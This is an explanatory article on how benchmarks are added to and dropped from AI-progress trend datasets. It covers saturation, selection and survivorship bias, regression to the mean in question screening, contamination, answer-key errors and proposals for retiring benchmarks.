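# How benchmarks enter and leave the datasets used to chart AI progress

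## What is a trend dataset, and why does its list of benchmarks keep changing?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and other people collect those scores over the years in trend datasets to see how fast AI is improving. The maintainers of a trend dataset often change its list of benchmarks, adding ones that current models mostly fail and no longer tracking ones that models have mastered or that researchers have stopped caring about. These changes matter because the rate of progress a reader infers from the data depends partly on which benchmarks supplied the scores.

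### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

General tests of language models since 2018 show how quickly one benchmark replaces another. GLUE, released in April 2018, combines nine English tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, described even their best model's score as fairly low. Fifteen months later, the test could measure little further progress. The top score in early July 2019 was 88.4, against 87.1 for human non-experts, according to Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*.

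SuperGLUE replaced GLUE, keeping its two hardest tasks and adding six others. Its makers rejected candidate tasks on which an existing model already did too well. At launch, their best model scored 71.5 and humans scored 89.8. Wang and colleagues expected this gap to be hard to close, but models closed it in about a year. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) cited that speed as a reason to build a broader test. Their test, MMLU, has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, and the best model they tried scored 48.9%. They put expert level at 89.8%, coincidentally the same figure as the human score on SuperGLUE.

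MMLU lasted longer. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on it in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025, after which AI companies stopped reporting it, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) had introduced a successor in January 2025, with 2,500 questions that leading models had got wrong in screening. The best score on the full set at launch was 8.0%. The 13.4% often cited as the launch record comes from a model that took only the text questions. Lee reports that the leading score had reached 44.7% by April 2026.

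None of these four tests covers anything close to a decade. Anyone charting progress from 2018 to the present has to switch from one test to the next, and the scores can't be converted between tests. For example, 88 on GLUE and 8% on Humanity's Last Exam were both records in their day, but you can't tell from the two scores how much better the second model was.

### Floors, ceilings and saturation

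A frontier model is one that performed at or near the best level available when it was released. A benchmark is useful for distinguishing frontier models only when their scores fall between its floor and its ceiling. The floor is the score a model gets with no relevant ability. On MMLU, where each question has four options, random guessing gives a floor of 25%, and three of the four sizes of GPT-3 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored almost exactly that. The ceiling is the highest score a model can legitimately reach, which is often below 100%. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so Lee puts its ceiling near 93%. Frontier models since 2024 have scored between 88% and 93%, so close together that the differences could be noise.

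A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, usually near the maximum, that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) use the term only when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation, which may end when a new kind of model arrives. They rightly leave human-level performance out of their definition, because models that all beat the human score can still differ widely from one another. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they examined were saturated.

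A benchmark's absence from a company's report is weaker evidence. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 came out without MMLU scores. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a developer may leave out a test because of its cost or for strategic reasons.

### The main kinds of trend dataset

Perhaps the best-known kind is the chart of scores against human level. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, drew the version that others copied. Each benchmark has its own line, which starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a model matches humans. The lines for older tests take many years to climb, those for newer tests only a few, and Kiela and colleagues concluded that a milestone which used to take decades had become routine. Contextual AI (2023), in *Plotting Progress in AI*, updated the figure with newer language benchmarks and gave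 the formula:

position = (score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The distance from that score to human level is 18.3 points for SuperGLUE and 40.9 for MMLU, so a nine-point gain covers about half the distance on SuperGLUE but less than a quarter on MMLU. A steep line on this chart can therefore mean that progress was fast or that the initial gap was small.

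Our World in Data's chart *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* covers twelve benchmarks, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, with data from 1998 to 2023. It was still online in late 2026 but did not include Humanity's Last Exam.

Yearly reports are a second kind. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), for example, has a section that compares benchmark scores with human performance. Many charts use data from repositories of published results, including Our World in Data's *ImageNet*, which graphs image-labelling accuracy using data from the website Papers with Code. Composite indices merge many benchmarks into one number per model. The research group Epoch AI maintains one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmarks statistically using models tested on several of the same benchmarks.

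### The score curve

To see what turnover does to any of these datasets, it helps to have a rule that connects a model's ability with its score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, use an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, a single number that can't be observed directly and is meant to predict the model's scores across benchmarks. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope, a, sets how fast the score rises with capability, and it reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. Statisticians call this kind of assumed curve a link function. Ho and colleagues grant that no single number can capture everything a model can do, but they chose the simplest version to see whether it would work.

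With a slope of 2.2, a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty (C − D = −1) has an expected score of 1/(1 + exp(2.2)), or about 10%. The expected score is 50% for a model at the benchmark's difficulty and about 90% for a model one unit above it. It is about 1% two units below and about 99% two units above.

The formula gives scores from 0% to 100%. If a test has a higher floor or a lower ceiling, its difficulty is the capability at which a model scores halfway between the two. For MMLU, that halfway score is about 59%. GPT-2's score of 32.4% was about a tenth of the way from floor to ceiling, GPT-3's 43.9% was a little over a quarter of the way, and GPT-4's 86.4% was nine-tenths.

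The same small improvement in capability changes a model's score much less near the ends of the curve than in the middle. With a slope of 2.2, an extra tenth of a unit of capability adds 5.5 percentage points for a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, but only 0.3 points for a model two units lower. Random variation in scores also shrinks toward the ends, but not enough to compensate. If questions are independent and marked right or wrong, measuring capability to a given precision takes about 21 times as many questions two units from the difficulty as it does in the middle. The problem is worse on real tests, because lucky guesses and faulty answer keys matter most where differences in capability barely change the score. Phan and colleagues caution that small movements near zero on Humanity's Last Exam are poor evidence of progress.

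Scores that Epoch AI published in 2025 for three mathematics benchmarks show the pattern in real models. GSM8K has school word problems, OTIS Mock AIME has competition problems, and FrontierMath has much harder problems written by mathematicians. A dash means the data include no score for that test.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B (July 2023) | 17% | – | – |
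| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | – | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5, high setting (August 2025) | – | 91% | 27% |

GSM8K clearly separates the first two models, but GPT-4 already scores close to the maximum. On the competition problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o score almost the same, and GPT-5 scores far higher than both. No model in the table has a score on all three tests, partly because running GPT-5 on school word problems would reveal very little.

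How long a benchmark stays useful depends on its slope. A score climbs from 10% to 90% over about 4.4/a units of capability, where a is the slope, so the climb takes two units at a slope of 2.2 and one unit at 4.4. If frontier models gained one unit a year, a benchmark would need a slope of about 0.44 to stay between 10% and 90% for ten years. It would have to mix tasks that most of today's models pass with tasks that no model will pass for years. GLUE's successors were built in nearly the opposite way, from tasks just beyond the models of the time. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years.

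### Two kinds of selection

*Dynatask* (2022) describes replacing tests as part of how benchmarking works. When models do very well on the accepted benchmark, researchers create another. People who maintain trend datasets also look for tests that models have not yet mastered. Epoch AI, for example, lists "unsaturated" among the qualities it looks for in a benchmark.

Trend datasets select benchmarks by difficulty. People track a test while frontier models score in the middle of its range, which is sensible because scores there are most informative. But scores also rise fastest there for a given gain in capability, so the dataset consists largely of the steep parts of each benchmark's curve and omits the flat parts before and after.

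In selection on progress, researchers drop a benchmark because its scores are not moving, whatever their level. Suppose the best model scores 30% on each of two benchmarks, and two years later the record is 70% on one and 32% on the other. Both scores are still mid-range, so a maintainer who selects only on difficulty keeps both benchmarks. But the second is uninteresting to report on, so developers leave it out of their announcements. New results become scarce, and before long the dataset contains only the benchmark whose scores rose.

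Scores on a benchmark that looks stuck may also start to rise. Progress on one of GLUE's nine tasks, working out what a pronoun refers to, was so slow at first that many entrants simply submitted the most common answer for every item. Wang and colleagues report that the best accuracy then reached 90.4% within a few months in 2019. Because the task was part of a larger suite, entrants had a reason to keep submitting results on it, which they would not have had if it were a stand-alone benchmark.

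Losing the stalled tests produces survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group by only the members that remain in the data. For example, suppose ten investment funds open in the same year. Five earn 8%, and the other five earn nothing and close. A database of open funds would show an average return of 8%, but someone who invested equally in all ten would have earned 4%.

A stalled benchmark resembles a closed fund more closely than a saturated one does. Both leave the list, but a saturated benchmark has a well-documented rise that can still be plotted from the old scores, while a stalled one leaves a short flat line or a single score from the paper that introduced it. Such short records are common. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) includes a count of 3,765 benchmarks with at least one published result, of which only 1,935 (51%) had results from three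 or more dates. Some of the rest may have been hard and others merely new or unpopular, but the count does not distinguish them.

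## What gets a benchmark into a trend dataset?

A benchmark's scores usually appear in a trend dataset only after four steps: someone builds the test, existing models do badly on it, developers and other researchers start using it, and the compiler of a dataset adds it. Humanity's Last Exam has been through all four, and its makers documented the early steps in detail.

### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

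The exam's organisers, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, invited questions from September 16 to November 15, 2024, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper.

Contributors first had to try each question on several frontier models. Phan and colleagues accepted a short-answer question only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, they allowed one model to be right, in case it had guessed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of these produced a question that passed, according to the *Nature* version of the paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Reviewers with graduate degrees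 cut the 13,000 questions to 6,000. The organisers then picked 2,500 for the public exam and kept others as a private set.

When the organisers ran the screening models on the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. These models had already failed nearly all of the questions, so one might have expected scores even closer to zero. Guessing explains some of the difference, since about 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, and random guessing on those would earn up to 4.8% on the whole exam. The *Nature* paper attributes the non-zero scores to noise, as a model may answer a question wrongly on one run and correctly on the next.

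### Regression to the mean

If test-makers keep questions because a model failed them, and some of those failures were bad luck, the same model will score higher on a rerun without having improved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When a result is extreme partly because of luck, the next one tends to be less extreme.

Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions and try each one once on a single model. The model has no chance of answering 500 of them correctly, a 20% chance on each of another 300, and an 80% chance on each of the remaining 200. The test-makers keep every question the model gets wrong.

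| Chance of a right answer | Questions written | Questions kept | Right answers expected on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 20% | 300 | 240 | 48 |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 32 |
| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 80 |

The model scored zero on these 780 questions during screening. On a rerun it should get about 80 right, or 10.3%. In general, if p is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, the expected score on the rerun is

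Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

where both sums run over all the questions written. The factor 1 − p is the chance that a question survives the screening. The rerun score would be zero only if the model were perfectly consistent, with every p equal to 0 or 1.

Stricter screening shrinks the effect. If the test-makers in the example kept only questions that the model failed four times in a row, the rerun score would be about 4%. Letting contributors revise and resubmit enlarges it. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of correctly answering each of five slightly different versions of a question. If the attempts are independent, the model has a 67% chance of failing at least one. Humanity's Last Exam encouraged such revisions when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. This helped weed out lucky guesses, but it also gave each question more chances to be accepted because a model happened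 to fail a version it could usually answer.

The jump happens only once. In the example, the expected score on a third or tenth run is also 10.3%. The jump often doesn't appear in trend datasets, because compilers record the scores from the finished test and not the zeros from the screening. For example, the launch scores for Humanity's Last Exam were already from reruns.

A smaller distortion can remain, because the screening selects questions that particular models got wrong. The model in the example would have scored 22% on all 1,000 questions. Another model with the same overall score, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the first model's, would score about 22% on the 780 that were kept. A chart would show the record doubling even though the second model was no more capable. In practice, models tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gap should be narrower. It was probably small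 on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out too late to be used in the screening, scored 7.8%, about the same as o1. The distortion no longer affects the comparison once the old and new records both belong to models that weren't used in the screening.

### From 8% to 74.2%

The record score on Humanity's Last Exam has since risen far more than the screening could explain. The first three scores below are from the *Nature* paper. The fourth is from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, and the last is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

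| Model | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (at launch, early 2025) | 8.0% | Full exam |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 21.6% | Full exam |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 25.3% | Full exam |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 55.5% | 2,158 text-only questions |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 74.2% | With tools |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Tools such as web search and code execution raise scores, but not by enough to explain much of the gain. Another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to a summary of its test results. Subtracting that difference of about eight points from the latest record would still leave a gain of about 58 points in under two years. Developers have also had access to the public questions since early 2025, so some of the answers may be in training data.

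The highest achievable score on the exam is uncertain too. Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with about 15.4% of its answers. If the experts were right every time, a perfect model would score only about 85%, and a score of 74.2% would be closer to saturation than it looks. Screening questions against models probably made this worse. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the faulty question passes the difficulty check.

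The exam has also changed. Its makers settled on the 2,500 public questions in April 2025, after removing some questions and replacing part of them from a backup pool, according to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research group. In September 2026 they updated HLE-Rolling, a version whose questions change over time, by swapping some easy questions for harder ones they had held back. The same model can score lower after such a swap, so a chart that joins scores from before and after it combines results from two benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes another version, HLE-Diamond, as a refined and updated set of 1,000 questions. The company has added HLE-Diamond to its composite index and moved the original exam to its list of legacy tests, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

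### Adoption and the compiler's rules

A hard benchmark still needs people to run it, because most compilers can't afford to run every benchmark on every model and rely partly on scores that others publish. Those scores are incomplete even for Humanity's Last Exam, which attracts far more attention than most published benchmarks. Anthropic's comparison table from November 2026 has scores on the exam for four models, including GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%, but none for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

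Epoch AI says it looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. A new test is usually unsaturated, but it takes time to become widely used, and models keep improving in the meantime. A benchmark is therefore both unsaturated and widely used only for a limited period, which may be short if models master it quickly.

Epoch AI began its own testing with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. It chose them because they were easy to run, not yet saturated and already popular. As scores on MATH Level 5 neared the maximum, it added the harder OTIS Mock AIME. It also added FrontierMath. Among tests that other organisations run, it prioritises those that are rigorous, widely cited, close to valuable real-world work and too expensive for Epoch AI to run itself.

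The statistics behind the Epoch Capabilities Index impose two further conditions. Every benchmark must have scores between 0 and 1. This rules out WebDev Arena, which rates models through head-to-head contests, because such ratings have no maximum and depend on the opponents. Each model also needs results on at least four benchmarks to get an index value. A benchmark that hardly anyone runs contributes little to such an index, however good its questions are, because a few scores are weak evidence of how hard it is.

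Artificial Analysis is more explicit about choosing tests that tell the best models apart. In June 2026 it replaced two of the agent tests in its index with newer versions that "better separate frontier models" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). For example, it replaced a test of customer service in telecoms with a harder one set in banking. Choosing tests this way makes the index more useful to someone picking a model today. It also keeps moving the index toward tests on which models still have plenty of room to improve.

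### Adding old benchmarks afterwards

Epoch AI also added older benchmarks to its original list, using scores from the technical reports and model cards that developers publish when they release a model. It did so because easier tests are needed to tell early models apart, and because a wider range of difficulty makes the capability estimates more precise.

But adding 2020 benchmarks to a dataset in 2025 can bias it toward tests that showed progress, even if the compiler has no such preference. A compiler gathering published scores in 2025 would find little data on tests that developers stopped reporting when scores stalled. If someone had chosen a set of tests in 2020 and kept running them all, their dataset would include the flat lines as well as the rising ones.

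The scores may also differ from those a tracker would have collected. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024, whereas Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in test setup. It also accepts that developers may publish only their best results, and tries to offset this with its own runs and independent leaderboards, which report scores whatever the outcome. Those checks help least with the older benchmarks, whose scores came from the developers. Epoch AI also cannot rerun some early models, such as PaLM and Gopher, because Google and DeepMind used them only internally.

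### What a hard test now costs

Building a test that models fail used to be cheap. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, recalls that it was almost "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero". In the same conversation, a colleague put spending on today's hard benchmarks in the millions of dollars. The prize money for Humanity's Last Exam came to $200 per public question, not counting the reviewers' time. Benchmarks with long tasks can cost much more. Establishing a human baseline for 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 40 hours requires 4,000 hours of work if two people attempt each task.

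Building a benchmark also takes time, and models improve in the meantime. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI developed MirrorCode, in which an AI must recreate a program using its documentation and a copy it can run, without seeing the source code. Adamczewski expected this to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. They could recreate a 16,000-line program that he guesses would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI help.

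Burnham suggests releasing a few hard sample tasks first and abandoning the benchmark if models solve them. Adamczewski thinks more engineers would have sped up MirrorCode, and guesses that AI tools already double the pace of building benchmarks. Both expect people to keep paying for hard tests, because knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI improves.

Burnham also argues that a test is still informative if models have already mastered it when it is released, because it shows that they improved faster than its builders expected. But someone compiling a dataset of unsaturated benchmarks would leave it out, so trend datasets may miss some of the strongest evidence of rapid progress. This omission hides fast progress, so it works against the survivorship bias described earlier, which hides slow progress.

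Some hard tests still take little effort to build. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes one that Epoch staff made by photographing the labelled parts of an IKEA kit and asking models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models got around 40% right. The article suggests that one person could still build an interesting image-based test in a week. It describes the old approach as obsolete only for text questions that are easy to grade and take experts no more than several hours.

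Test-makers can also create room for improvement by changing the scoring rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 easy prompts, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, chosen partly because a frontier model's failure on them would be surprising. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, so the test would normally look nearly saturated. When models had to succeed consistently across four related prompts, the average fell to 85.8%. Much of that drop is simple arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each try, gets four in a row right only about 89% of the time.

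### Tests above human expert level

Epoch AI also proposes setting tasks that no human expert has managed. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of interesting mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, and whose solutions a computer program can check. Finding problems that meet all these conditions is slow. Burnham reviews every one and says that AI has been little help in coming up with them.

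Other tests have no fixed right answer, and the goal is to get the best result possible. PostTrainBench measures how well an AI system can improve another model through further training. ALE-bench contains programming problems that always leave room to look for better solutions, and AlgoTune measures how much an AI system can speed up numerical software. AI systems can still improve on tests like these after matching the best human result, so the tests could stay useful for longer than an exam with an answer key.

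Benchmarks based on open problems or speed-ups are harder to fit into a trend dataset. Epoch AI acknowledges that simple accuracy may not suit its open problems, where each solution is worth studying on its own. A speed-up has no natural maximum, so anyone compiling a dataset of scores between 0 and 1 has to decide which speed-up scores 1. If a tenfold speed-up scores 1 and the score is proportional to the speed-up, going from twofold to fourfold raises the score from 0.2 to 0.4. On a logarithmic scale, where running at the original speed scores 0, the same improvement raises it from 0.3 to 0.6.

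## When and why do benchmarks leave?

Few benchmarks are officially retired. Their lines on a chart end when developers stop publishing scores or the people who compile the dataset stop collecting them. The reason they stopped affects how much a reader can trust the line. If models mastered the test, the line is a full record of their progress on it, but if the questions were faulty or the answers had leaked, the last part of the line may be wrong.

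### Six reasons why a line ends

The best-known reason benchmarks leave is saturation. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, took longer than most benchmarks to saturate. When it came out in November 2023, GPT-4 had the best score, 38.8%. By late 2025, five developers each had a model that scored between 82.9% and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, according to data collected by Akhtar and colleagues. On May 5, 2026, Epoch AI called the test "clearly saturated".

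Errors in the questions can also end a series. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update of June 12, 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. FrontierMath kept its name, but scores on the old and new versions come from different tests.

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers have got into models' training data. On February 23, 2026, OpenAI gave it as one of two reasons for no longer reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, models must fix 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check each fix. The projects and the fixes written by human programmers are public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how researchers had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic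 and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text.

A model with such memories can pass tests that it could hardly pass from the problem description alone. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a particular parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning correctly named the software release that had introduced it. Schmon argues more generally in *Measuring the Ruler* that a score supports a claim about a system's ability only if someone has validated the test for that system. On this view, a score of 80% can mean different things for two models with different training histories.

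SWE-bench Verified was itself a replacement for the original SWE-bench. OpenAI published it in August 2024 because some of the original's tests rejected correct fixes and many of its problem descriptions left out necessary details. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. Composite indices are also replaced by new versions.

High cost usually leaves gaps in a benchmark's series of results rather than ending it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which compares AI agents on nine benchmarks, came out in October 2025 without a result for Claude Opus 4.1 on the web-browsing test Online Mind2Web. The researchers estimated that the evaluations would cost about $20,000, compared with an average of a little over $450 for that benchmark. Most runs are affordable. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the total for 242 runs on the leaderboard's benchmarks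 at about $46,000, or $190 each. But one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a set of software problems that include images, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model in *EarlyEval* (2026). In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each of five AI systems $300 for each of 68 unsolved mathematical problems, or up to $20,400 per system. When evaluations cost this much, evaluators are most likely to skip the expensive models, which are often the most capable, so the published record may understate what AI can do.

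Finally, a leaderboard may close or fall out of date. Papers with Code, the website behind Our World in Data's ImageNet chart, collected results from published papers until Meta shut it down in July 2025. CodeSOTA, a site that hopes to replace it, gives the dates as July 24–25 in its *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. According to Coursera, the old site had 1,500 leaderboards and its data remain public. A chart that relies on this archive can't show any progress models have made on those benchmarks since the shutdown.

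### Which tests developers drop

Developers rarely explain a missing score as fully as OpenAI did. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) found 52 benchmarks in what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published about their models up to August 2025. Once a company's models scored high on a benchmark, the company tended to report scores on it less often for later models, or stopped reporting them. They describe this as a recurring pattern but don't give a rate. They suggest that companies drop a benchmark because it no longer separates models or because a harder or updated version has appeared. For example, some companies moved from MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, to a subset called MATH-500.

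A benchmark counted as solved if any of the three companies had a model that reached 80%. By that measure, 27 were solved and 25 were not. Of the unsolved benchmarks, 15 had come out in 2025 and eight in 2024. The other two were ActivityNet (2015) and EgoSchema (2023), which both test whether a model understands video.

Deveci and Ataman concluded that models master benchmarks quickly, and thought it highly plausible that scores on many of the 25 benchmarks would pass 80% within one or two years. The record on SWE-bench Verified, one of the 25, rose from 74.9% in August 2025 to 80.9% in February 2026, the month OpenAI announced that it had stopped using the test. The record on Humanity's Last Exam, another of the 25, had reached 74.2% by November 2026.

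However, the release dates are weaker evidence of speed than they seem. A benchmark from 2019 could enter the list only if a company was still reporting it several years later, so old benchmarks that developers stopped using before models solved them would be missing.

The 80% line is also a poor guide to whether a test is still useful. MMLU continued to separate leading models after GPT-4 passed 80%. If a test's answer key is wrong for a quarter of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 75%.

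### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues asked whether a benchmark still separates the best models, rather than using a fixed cut-off. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 model reports released between January 2022 and November 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and other major developers. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and met several other conditions, such as being text-only and having a current leaderboard. They then added a few from highly cited papers and searched for more to fill gaps, for example in languages other than English. The final sample had 60 benchmarks.

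Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap. For a test with n questions, they estimate the uncertainty in a score s, written as a fraction, as

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

They then calculate

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

index = exp(−R²)

where s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth-best. An index near 1 means that the gap is tiny compared with the uncertainty. On MATH-500, for example, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The gap is one point and the uncertainty 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and the index is 0.92.

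The table gives the index for MATH-500 and four other benchmarks. LiveBench regularly updates its questions to limit contamination, LiveCodeBench uses problems from programming contests, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between 1st and 5th (points) | R | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
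| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 |

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached at least 0.9.

The count of 29 depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The usual standard error divides by n, the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by the square root of n so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. This treats a 500-question test as if it had about 22 questions, which makes the uncertainty much larger. LiveCodeBench is one of the 29, but with the usual formula the gap between its first and fifth models would be 2.9 standard errors, enough to tell them apart.

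When the researchers tried the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. The ranking from least to most saturated changed much less, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two rankings. A wider margin than the usual one may be justified because leaderboards differ in how they run and score a test. Even so, the study is better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

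### What predicted saturation

Age and test size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the analysis that considered all the properties together. About 43% of benchmarks released in the previous two years were highly saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old. That difference wasn't statistically significant by itself. It also comes from comparing old and new benchmarks at one moment, so it doesn't show how quickly any particular test saturated.

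Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. If the top scores stay the same and the number of questions quadruples, R² doubles, which squares the index. LiveCodeBench's index would fall from 0.77 to 0.59, taking it out of the highly saturated group without any change in the models. Adding questions helps distinguish models with close scores, but it doesn't make a test harder, so it doesn't keep the best models from approaching the ceiling.

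Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference to saturation. When they presented the study in June 2026, Akhtar and colleagues listed private test sets among the safeguards that don't work. But their sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, too few to rule out a useful benefit. A private test set may also guard against contamination even if it doesn't delay saturation.

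The comparison of answer formats used more data. The 28 benchmarks with closed answers, such as multiple choice, were about as saturated as the 31 with open-ended answers. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger, with an average age of 33 months against 49. Citation counts had no significant link with saturation after the researchers accounted for age. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to last longer than others of similar age, but crowdsourced ones tend to be older, which makes it hard to separate the effect of who wrote a benchmark from the effect of its age.

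The sampling limits all these findings. Tests that appear in five developers' reports are ones that developers kept using, so a test they tried twice and dropped would probably be missing, whether models had mastered it at once or made no progress. The requirement for a current leaderboard excluded BIG-Bench, a well-known collection of hundreds of tasks, because recent results were too scarce. The study therefore covers few benchmarks that had already left, and the rate of 29 out of 60 applies to popular tests that people still run. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may over-represent widely used benchmarks.

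### Bunched scores below the ceiling

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if its top scores are bunched near the ceiling, and stagnant if they are bunched well below it. The index measures only the bunching. Because the true ceiling is usually unknown, they use the best observed score in its place, which puts the leading model at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench therefore has a higher index than MATH-500, although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as stagnant, so their 29 highly saturated benchmarks include at least one that doesn't meet their definition of saturation.

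The formula also tends to give stagnant benchmarks higher values, because random variation in a score is largest near 50%. If the top five models on a 500-question test are within one point of each other, the index is 0.92 when they score around 99%, as on MATH-500, but more than 0.99 when they score around 50%.

Removing every benchmark with an index above 0.9 would remove both those with little room for improvement, such as MATH-500, and those whose scores have stagnated. Dropping MATH-500 loses little information, since hardly any further progress could show up on it. But scores on a stagnant benchmark may later rise. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, where stagnation ended after a breakthrough in model design. A compiler who had dropped it while the scores were bunched would have missed the later progress.

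An exit rule could also require scores to be near the ceiling, but the ceiling can be hard to find. Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the record at 80.9%. Models might have stalled with 19 points still to gain, or flaws in the remaining problems might have put the ceiling below 100%. To find out, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve over 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). For example, some hidden tests required a function name that the problem description didn't mention, and others checked for features it didn't specify.

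If those 82 problems are impossible to solve honestly and the other 418 are sound, the highest score a model could honestly earn is 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%, so the benchmark would have been close to saturation. Contamination makes even that estimate uncertain, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass some of the flawed problems, and the 80.9% may include such passes.

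### Proposals for formal retirement

OpenAI's audit was voluntary, and most benchmarks never get one. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, proposed a formal process for retiring them, with seven possible grounds:

- saturation
- contamination
- statistical bias, such as a test in which nearly every correct answer is the same
- a high rate of errors in the answer key
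- a task that has been solved or no longer matters
- assumptions that no longer hold
- changes over time in what the task or its labels mean

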